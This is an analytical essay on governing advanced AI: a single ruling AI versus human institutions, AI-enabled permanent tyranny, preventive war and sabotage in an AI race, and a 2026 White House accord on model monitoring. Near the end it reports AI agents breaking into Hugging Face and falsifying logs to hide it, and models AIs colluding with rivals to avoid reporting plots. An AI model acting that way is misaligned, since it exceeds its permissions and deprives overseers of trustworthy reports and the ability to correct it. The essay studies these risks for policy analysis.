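Refusal becomes harder to define when authorities disagree. If a president and a parliament each claim that the law is on their side, human soldiers each decide whom to obey, and a split among them may force a compromise. A single AI would settle the dispute everywhere at once by taking a side. If it stood aside, it would favour whoever already held the government buildings. The AI would therefore hold some final authority even if it never gave an order.

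How much authority people give the AI depends on what it may refuse. An AI that could veto only a short list of acts, such as mass killing, cancelling elections or altering its own loyalties, would have much less power than one that governed. People could keep some control over the list by allowing changes only after a long delay and with very broad support. This seems the best compromise for anyone who wants a single AI, since it would stop a sudden seizure of power without giving the AI general authority. It would be weaker against a patient ruler with a large majority, who could eventually change the list. The AI would also still have to judge correctly whether an act was on the list, for example whether postponing an election during a war amounts to cancelling it.

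### What AI leaders say about a handover

Some people who are building advanced AI oppose letting it rule. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as humans in every field. He wanted technology that gives all humans more agency, and thought this was possible if the whole industry left its "default path".

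Wang said much less about who should control the AI. In a second post, reported in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all labs to use most of their computing power to serve people and customers rather than to make AI that improves itself. That would slow progress toward superintelligence, but it would leave the companies in charge of what they had built.

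Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that government should intervene. Fithian wanted an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China, which would take power away from the industry's leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang by calling for a ban on superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger was the "technofascists" who control the technology.

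Wang's posts show that a senior figure in the industry takes the loss of human control seriously. They are weak evidence about timing, because he relied on a reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and Common Dreams described the proof as unverified. His company is also competing to build the technology. Keeping AI obedient to people would prevent the handover he opposes, but not the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe.

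### How tyrannies have ended

The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last in their worst form. The Nazis had ruled Germany for less than 13 years when they lost the war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao died. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his work on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses these cases and asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

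Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime survives its founder only if the next leaders are equally committed. But while freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith in the system. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government. An obedient superintelligence that ruled the world would bring both, because it could carry out a dead founder's instructions for ever and there would be no freer country left to learn from.

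In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. Unless he is certain that a world government will form, this implies a higher chance of lasting tyranny if one does. For example, if he thought a world government had a 25 per cent chance of forming, the implied figure would be 20 per cent. His estimate predates modern AI. He also fears that exaggerated worries about other disasters could become the excuse for a world government, and suggests that unification may be the greater threat.

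Rival states have sometimes ended atrocities by force. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which began in December 1978, drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had killed at least 1.5 million of the country's roughly 8 million people. Emigration can also put pressure on a government. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its rulers built the Berlin Wall to stop them, and another exodus in 1989 helped bring down the regime. West Germany also gave East Germans a nearby example of a richer and freer society. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people under a world government could not "vote with their feet", and Bostrom's main objection to a singleton is much the same.

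These pressures often fail. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 despite hostile neighbours, thousands of defectors and the example of a prosperous South Korea. Foreign enemies can also give a tyrant an excuse for emergency powers. A reader of Caplan's 2005 post argued that a world government would lack this excuse, and that a constitution with balanced powers could restrain it. Another reader answered that governments already ignore such constitutions, and would ignore them more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have little need for such an excuse.

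### How AI could make a regime permanent

No past regime could ensure that later generations would share its aims. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could solve this problem even if it were only about as capable as people. A regime could store its values in AI systems that would judge new situations as the founders intended. Digital error correction would keep the stored copies exact, and storing them in many places would ensure that some survived any local disaster.

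Storing an exact copy of the AI isn't enough to preserve its goals, because they may change as it learns from experience. The regime could restart an original copy for each important decision, or ask several copies with different experiences and follow the majority. If each of nine copies had an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting from its original goals, a majority would drift only about 0.09 per cent of the time. Voting would not help against a flaw that all the copies shared. A very cautious regime could also forbid the kinds of thinking that might change the AI's values, but this would halt progress in philosophy.

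The regime would also need to stop outsiders from overthrowing it. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, its loyal AI systems could watch everyone closely enough to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues think such a regime could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless it met an alien civilisation.

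These claims are about what would be possible, and Finnveden and colleagues say much less about how likely it is. They assume that people have learned to align AI, which they accept may not happen. They also point out that almost nobody might choose to create an institution whose goals they could never change. Holden Karnofsky uses lock-in in his case for the importance of this century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill suggests that institutions enforced by AI and a global concentration of power are among several developments that could have extremely persistent effects, but says he is not very confident that they will occur.

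Even a regime that lasted only 500 years would leave some 20 generations unable to correct it. Finnveden and colleagues note that the same methods could preserve democracy or a ban on certain weapons, so permanence is not always harmful. But people can be wrong about which values deserve to last. If the great powers of 1800 had been able to make their laws permanent, slavery would still be legal in much of the world. It would be safer to make a few protections, such as the right to replace the government, very hard to remove than to make a whole set of values permanent.

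### Whether good rule is enough

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as "non-domination", a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in her life, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may do as she likes all day, but only with his permission, which he could withdraw tomorrow. Everyone under a ruler who could not be removed would be in a similar position, so Pettit's account implies that something would be wrong even if the ruler were wise and kind and nobody suffered.

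Unchecked power may also change whoever holds it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can criticise them, refuse to work with them or vote them out. A ruler who needed nobody would not face these pressures, and the position would attract people who wanted power for its own sake. This argument applies most strongly to a human ruler with an obedient AI, because a value-aligned AI might keep its values without social pressure, though nobody yet knows how to verify that it would.

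Defenders of a single AI can reply that survival comes first, because the dead have no freedom. They can add that people already live under domination. A farmer in Kenya has no vote on whether Washington or Moscow starts a nuclear war that could starve her family. If one AI removed that threat and otherwise left her alone, fewer powers could interfere in her life. They are right that human-led governance also falls well short of non-domination. However, nothing would restrain the AI, whereas nuclear states restrain one another to some extent.

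A more ambitious reply is that an AI could preserve self-government. It might enforce a ban on nuclear weapons, guarantee free elections and leave everything else to voters. Most people would probably find this far more acceptable than rule by a dictator. Whether voters would be free from domination depends on who can change the arrangement. If the AI allows elections only because it chooses to, voters still govern by its permission. They would be free in Pettit's sense if they could overrule the AI or switch it off, but the arrangement would then be a form of human-led governance.

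A worldwide vote to give an AI permanent authority wouldn't fully solve the problem of consent, because people born later would have had no part in the vote and no way to reverse it. They could consent or refuse only if the arrangement came up for renewal, say every 20 years, and the AI stepped down if it lost. A multinational body could have the power to remove it between votes.

### Permanent tyranny against mass death

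If a single AI lowers the risk of mass death but raises the risk of permanent tyranny, the choice depends on how bad each would be. Let a permanent tyranny be *t* times as bad as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Suppose, with invented figures, that human-led governance carries a 20 per cent chance of the catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of the tyranny, while a single AI carries a 2 per cent chance of the catastrophe and a 15 per cent chance of the tyranny. The AI is the better choice only if

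0.02 + 0.15*t* < 0.20 + 0.01*t*,

which means that *t* must be below about 1.3. If safeguards cut the AI's chance of tyranny to 5 per cent, the limit rises to 4.5. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny twice as bad as the catastrophe would reject the AI in the first case and accept it in the second.

People can reasonably choose very different values of *t*. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more people than any war in history, but the survivors could rebuild and their descendants could live freely. A permanent tyranny might kill fewer people at first but would harm every later generation. But most of its subjects might still live long and fairly happy lives, whereas a nuclear war would cut its victims' lives short.

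If the alternative to permanent tyranny is human extinction, permanence counts against both. Someone who thinks that most lives under the tyranny would still be worth living has a strong reason to prefer it to extinction, but someone who expects endless misery could reasonably think extinction is less bad.

Some defenders of concentrated power argue that the tyranny would be mild, because a superintelligence would create so much wealth that even a slightly generous ruler could give everyone a very good life at almost no cost to himself. That is plausible if the ruler is merely selfish. But some rulers harm people for reasons other than wealth, as the Khmer Rouge did, and an ideologue or a sadist with a superintelligence might not be generous at all.

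A tyrant could also commit mass murder. If a world ruler killed the same share of humanity as the Khmer Rouge killed of Cambodia, about 1.5 billion people would die, well above the threshold of a tenth. Those deaths belong in the AI's chance of catastrophe, and *t* should then cover only the oppression, so that the calculation doesn't count them twice. Putting an obedient AI's chance of catastrophe as low as 2 per cent therefore means assuming that its masters will almost never use it for mass murder.

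## The risk of war on the way to a single AI

Before a superintelligence could rule the world, someone would have to build it while other states still had nuclear weapons and strong reasons to object. The attempt could cause the kind of war that supporters expect a single AI to prevent. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence has three dangers: a rival may win, fear of falling behind may lead to war, and the winner may lose control of what it has built. No state has gone to war over AI, so claims about this risk rest on bargaining theory, comparisons with nuclear weapons and expert judgement.

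### Three routes to a single AI

One project could pull ahead so fast that nobody could catch up, states could agree to create a ruling AI together, or one state could use AI to force the others to submit.

| Route | What rivals would see | What they would fear |
|---|---|---|
| Fast lead | Huge data centres, growing secrecy, sudden advances | Subjugation by the leader, or by an AI the leader can't control |
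| Agreement | Inspections, and talks about who designs and hosts the AI | Secret projects elsewhere, or a hidden loyalty in the shared AI |
| Force | Ultimatums, or attacks on their AI programmes | Losing their nuclear weapons before they can use them |

Rivals could badly misjudge the size of a lead, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. They might also treat a private company's lead as its government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go, in which the analysts saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

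Agreement would be the least alarming route to a single AI, but states might still fight over the terms. Powell (2006) finds that bargaining over anything that affects future bargaining power can fail because the side that gains can't bind itself not to exploit the gain, the same problem that leads to preventive war. Bargaining over the design of a ruling AI would be an extreme case of this problem.

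Rapid AI progress may also leave little time to negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that deals to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates. Faster change would shorten crises too. If history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the US would have taken a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

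Force is the most dangerous route to a single AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that if one side tried to stop the others from building comparable AI, the result would probably be a catastrophic war, because they would all think their survival was at stake.

### The preventive-war problem in numbers

In Fearon's bargaining model, suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 if they fight. State B has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today, so it can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from fighting. State A is about to finish a superintelligence that will make it certain to win, and the prize yields its value only after the superintelligence is finished.

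Once the AI is ready, A could get 100 − 10 = 90 by fighting, so it would reject any settlement that gave it less. B would lose 10 by fighting, so it would accept even a settlement that gave it nothing. Any settlement reached then would therefore give B between 0 and 10. B can expect 30 from war now, so it prefers to fight before the AI is ready.

As in the earlier example of a rising state, both sides would do better if A gave B 35 and kept 65, but B can't trust A to honour a promise to do so.

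In practice B would be unsure about A's prospects. Suppose B would get 40 if the balance of power stayed the same, and 10 if A gained a decisive advantage and exploited it. If *p* is the chance that A does this, waiting is worth 40 − 30*p* to B, and war is better only if *p* is above one third. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it to threaten other states' survival. If B thinks each of these is 80 per cent likely, *p* is 51 per cent and B attacks. If reassurance lowers only the last figure to 50 per cent, *p* falls to 32 per cent and B waits, so a promise may prevent a war even if B doesn't fully believe it.

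A figure of 10 is also far too low for the damage B would suffer in a war between nuclear powers. If the damage were 60, B could expect 40 − 60 = −20 from fighting today, so it should prefer even a settlement that left it nothing. It would attack only if its leaders thought subjugation was about as bad as nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to end the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

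In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, which is somewhat reassuring. But a superintelligence might make its owner invulnerable, which the Soviet and Chinese bombs did not threaten to do.

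Analysts disagree about the size of the risk. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's model and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND Corporation study, concludes that the probability of war is low. It also finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. A single ruling AI would need a permanent monopoly, so the danger of war would continue after one side had won the race.

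In *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the RAND study that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Telling governments how much AI could change the world may persuade them to take its dangers seriously, but it may also give them a reason to attack.

### Making a promise believable

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. Speeches prove little because any government can make them. Heavy spending in advance also proves little, because an aggressive government would spend as much for the chance to dominate later. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy. A sincere government could also lose an election, or change its mind once total power was within reach.

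A deposit might work better. In the example, A keeps 65 if it honours its promise and could take up to 100 if it doesn't, so the deposit must be worth more than 35 to A. Patell and Guest suggest the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a deposit that looks large today might matter little to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and its AI might help it take the deposit back by force.

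The United States could also build AI that refuses to help attack other states, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would then have to verify that the known systems worked as promised and that no secret ones existed. Even an AI that refused to attack anyone might invent something that people could turn into a weapon, or help design a successor willing to attack. Patell and Guest think that several partial measures together could be enough to reassure rivals who are uncertain about American power and intentions, but that it would be very difficult to reassure rivals who were sure that the United States could and would harm them.

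Other scholars think rising powers have good reasons to reassure their neighbours. Fuerst argues in a doctoral dissertation that the dangers of power shifts are generally overrated, because reassurance is common and effective. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states often limit their own future strength by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. A country that wanted AI mainly for medicine and economic growth could similarly limit its AI's power, but doing so would defeat the purpose of a project meant to create an AI that no rival could overrule.

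### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta executive Alexandr Wang expect that if a state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A rival would start with espionage. It might then secretly corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed badly, or openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling and power supply. If that failed, it could bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think states' AI projects are already exposed to such attacks, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars,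 and spies or hackers could still get in.

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks ordinary AI services by mistake. If this worked, no single AI would rule, and human governments would stay in charge, each able to wreck the others' most ambitious AI projects.

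The red lines are unclear, however. Hendrycks and colleagues see AI research that runs without people as the main danger, but developers are automating their work gradually. There is no obvious point at which a useful assistant becomes a bid for dominance. Two governments could draw the line in different places, and one could cross the other's without knowing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that independent companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, so the government may not fully control the work it is asked to stop.

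Detection is uncertain too. Satellite photographs can reveal a data centre but not whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Suppose a rival has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a secret project and an 80 per cent chance of disabling one that it detects. The project then has a 36 per cent chance of surviving. If the state behind it values success at 100, the expected gain from trying exceeds the expected loss unless the loss from failure is more than about 56 on the same scale. Sabotage may deprive a country of only a data centre and some time, whereas starting a nuclear war puts its cities at risk.

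Sabotage could also escalate. If each attack had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, ten attacks would carry a risk of about 18 per cent. A victim might not know whether damage to a power plant was meant to delay an AI project or to prepare for an invasion. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges without ending the programme. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

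Because of these problems, some critics prefer arrangements that don't rely on attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI might do, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A state confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first.

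### Disarming rivals without bloodshed

If one side pulled ahead very quickly, the contest might end before anyone could fight. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay well ahead and then use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume China would not attack first, and that the United States, once it had superintelligence, could either intimidate China or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

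The hope depends on finding almost every weapon. Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and 200 mobile missile launchers. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each submarine and a 99.9 per cent chance of disabling each launcher, all independently, its chance of disabling everything is

0.95⁶ × 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 60 per cent.

To have a 99 per cent chance of disabling all 206 targets, an AI would need about a 99.995 per cent chance of disabling each one. A flaw in the country's command network might let it disable them all at once, but an attack that relied on one flaw could also fail against every target.

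The attacker would also have to find hidden weapons, including stored warheads, bombs smuggled abroad and perhaps pathogens. Even a superintelligence could not be sure it had found them all if it had no information about some of them.

Disarming a nuclear rival would require leaving it no time to react. Missile defences and fleets of drones take time to build, and a rival that saw them being built might attack before they were ready. Preparations for hacking are easier to hide, but a government that suddenly lost contact with its missiles might assume that a nuclear attack had begun. If that government had automated its response, its remaining weapons might launch without any order.

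Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such plans, but Rendall and colleagues suggest that people may be no better placed to judge this than gorillas are to work out how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence on either side, but a poor basis for risking a nuclear war. A failure rate of just 5 per cent would equal the nuclear experts' median estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

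### How haste affects alignment

Even without a war, a race could produce a more dangerous AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful state has a 5 per cent chance of building a misaligned AI and a hasty one 25 per cent. A hasty state always beats a careful one, and two states working at the same pace are equally likely to win. Each state values winning with an aligned AI at 100 and losing to a rival's aligned AI at 0. The table shows one state's expected payoff, depending on how bad it thinks a misaligned AI would be.

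| What the two states do | Misaligned AI counts as −100 | Misaligned AI counts as −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| It hurries, its rival is careful | 50 | 25 |
| It is careful, its rival hurries | −25 | −50 |
| Both hurry | 12.5 | −12.5 |

If a misaligned AI counts as −100, each state does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up worse off than if both had been careful. If it counts as −200, a state does best by being careful if its rival is careful too. Greater fear of losing control can therefore make cooperation possible, though each side still has to trust the other. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared dangers such as misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

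A hasty attempt to build a single AI could also be riskier than not trying. In the earlier invented example, the attempt reduced the total risk only if the chance of alignment failure was below about 18 per cent, which is true of the careful project but not the hasty one.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI. By comparison, before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Not every developer would be as careful as Compton. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

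Aschenbrenner argued that a lead would improve safety because the leader could spend part of it on alignment. A project 12 months ahead could pause for six months and still finish first, which a project one month ahead could not do. This is a good reason to favor a large lead for a careful project. But trying to gain one may make rivals speed up, and the lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to pause when necessary.

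*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, states have a reason to race, but their rivals also have a reason to attack them. A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of the AI and prevent its own leaders from using it to seize power. If it had an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each of these three dangers, it would have a 51 per cent chance of overcoming all three.

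### How Washington and Beijing describe the race

American leaders often speak of AI as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also said that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher they quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". American policy has also been inconsistent, since the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. Public statements can't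 rule out a secret Chinese programme, but neither country has yet imposed the secrecy that surrounded the first nuclear weapons.

In September Washington announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence, and in November the American treasury secretary described an understanding on military AI. These suggest that the American and Chinese governments see some common danger, but neither, as announced, limits how fast the two countries may develop AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could itself persuade China to join one.

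## Better human governance and shared control of AI

Countries have alternatives to both a single ruling AI and government as it works today. They could give human institutions better AI tools, keep several AI projects that check one another, build advanced AI together, create an enforcer that blocks only a few weapons, or combine these arrangements. Nobody has tried any of them with a superintelligence, so the case for each rests mostly on argument. Agreements from the autumn of 2026 do show what governments and companies will currently accept.

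### Human institutions with AI help

AI could make arms treaties easier to verify. Suppose inspectors can visit 20 of a country's 1,000 industrial sites, one of which hides a banned weapons plant (the figures are invented). If they choose at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. An AI could instead pick the 20 most suspicious sites by comparing satellite images, purchases and electricity use. If its list has a 60 per cent chance of including the plant, the inspectors' chance of finding it rises to 60 per cent. Each government could run its own AI on the same data, so none would have to trust a rival's system. The inspectors would still need permission to enter the sites.

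Mediation is harder to improve. An AI mediator could privately ask each side for the least it would accept and announce only whether a deal was possible. But in the earlier bargaining example, a weak state A would gain as much by bluffing the mediator as by bluffing B directly. A smarter mediator doesn't remove that incentive unless it can inspect A's weapons and B trusts its report.

Defensive technology requires less trust. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants technology to advance quickly, with priority for tools that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. This approach suits pandemics, because one country's air filters and vaccines don't threaten other countries, but it is a poor fit for nuclear war, because a missile shield good enough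 to stop retaliation would also let its owner strike first.

Human institutions may also be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares very fast technological progress to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers would help, but people would still need time to think, and many official procedures have fixed timetables. For example, American regulators must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and their meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start using AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before progress accelerates. A ruling AI could still act faster than any government using such tools, but largely because it would not wait for people to agree.

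AI could help human institutions reduce the danger from false alarms and misread intentions, and detect and contain outbreaks sooner. These institutions would still have no sure way to stop a leader who deliberately ordered a nuclear strike or a state that hid a biological weapons programme. Countries seem likely to adopt tools and defences they can use alone. They seem much less likely to adopt measures that need rivals to cooperate, since the nuclear experts gave none of the six policies described earlier more than a 20 per cent chance of being adopted.

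### What governments and companies agreed in autumn 2026

The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents, which Trump and Xi agreed to in September, is a modest example of such cooperation. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger for a warning to be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson thinks any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

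Such a channel could prevent a war if it let one government explain that a rogue agent had caused an attack. But the other government might not believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Shared technical evidence, such as records of what the agent did, would make a true explanation easier to believe.

The accompanying dialogue could cover more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. In November he also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

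Neither measure limits what either country may build, and the two governments disagree about going further. China wants the United Nations to be central to governing AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported the same day that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled.

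The United States and China also kept competing over chips. Three days before that meeting, Washington announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

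On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, so the accord applies to today's models. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and suggests that it may later make sense to turn the promises into law.

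The four layers of control are less independent than they look. If the auditor and the board committee both rely on the company's own monitoring, and it misses 20 per cent of faults, they can't catch those faults either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing models, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. The accord is voluntary, but the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

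The companies have since accepted some deadlines. They met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

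If the companies keep these promises, they should catch rogue agents sooner, and their models should give less help to people trying to make a pathogen. The accord does not cover nuclear arsenals, secret laboratories or companies that have not signed. Team Human, a new movement described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), goes much further and demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

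### One Western project or several

The accord leaves the companies as rivals, but some people think Western governments should combine artificial general intelligence (AGI) development into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh this proposal in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

| Issue | Likely effect of a single project | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
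| Racing among Western developers | Less pressure to neglect safety | Regulation could also reduce the pressure, and rivals sometimes compete to be safer |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could widen the American lead, leaving time to slow down later | China might merge its own projects, and a project created to win would be harder to pause |
| Security | Fewer systems to protect, with more government help | Thieves and spies would try harder and might start sooner |
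| Power | Fewer outsiders able to expose abuses, less public access to the best AI, closer ties to the government | Legal checks and sales through many companies, which the project might later abandon |

Hadshar and Davidson find it unclear how centralising AI development would affect security and the race with China. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. This guess depends partly on their putting the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone more worried about misalignment could accept the same analysis and still prefer one project. They also acknowledge that regulation may not reduce racing, and that only a single project might be secure enough.

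They think running either arrangement well matters more than choosing between them. A single project could be restricted to the first stage of training and to safety tests, while private companies adapt and sell the results. If there are several projects, each could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model, a requirement the White House accord does not include.

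Rivals can check one another only if none gets too far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They also suggest making it sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the effective computing power used in training has been growing more than tenfold a year. At that rate, the buyers would be less than a year behind, but even that might be too far if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Selling the weights would also create more copies to steal, including some of models that could help someone make a pathogen.

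Keeping several AI projects does little directly to reduce the risk of nuclear war or engineered disease. Its main benefit is to make an AI-enabled coup harder, and it may also calm foreign governments if no single project seems about to dominate the world. It is the easiest arrangement to adopt because it already exists, but keeping the projects evenly matched would take new laws.

### When rival AIs fail to check one another

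More projects also mean more chances to build a dangerous AI. If five projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned superintelligence, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. If one such AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, a single project with the same 10 per cent risk is much safer. If a single aligned AI could contain all the misaligned ones, catastrophe would require all five projects to fail, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. The true risk probably lies between these two figures, and it depends on whether attack is easier than defence. An engineered pathogen is a worrying case, because an aligned AI might respond only after people had begun to die.

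One careful project could also improve other projects' chances of success by publishing a way to align AI or clear evidence that the usual methods fail. Commercial rivals may prefer to keep such discoveries secret.

AIs meant to watch each other might collude. Suppose an AI that cares only about its own reward would get 10 for reporting a rival's plot, or a 5 per cent chance of 1,000 for joining it. Joining is worth 50 on average, so the AI won't report the plot unless designers raise the reward for reporting or add a large enough penalty for joining. The nearly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to VOA. This shows that AI agents can cooperate against the people running them, but it is weaker evidence that rival companies' systems would collude, because those agents all came from one developer.

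Rival AIs could also fight, for the same reasons that states do. If they could inspect each other's code, they might make binding promises more easily than people can. But such promises would help them conspire as well as keep the peace.

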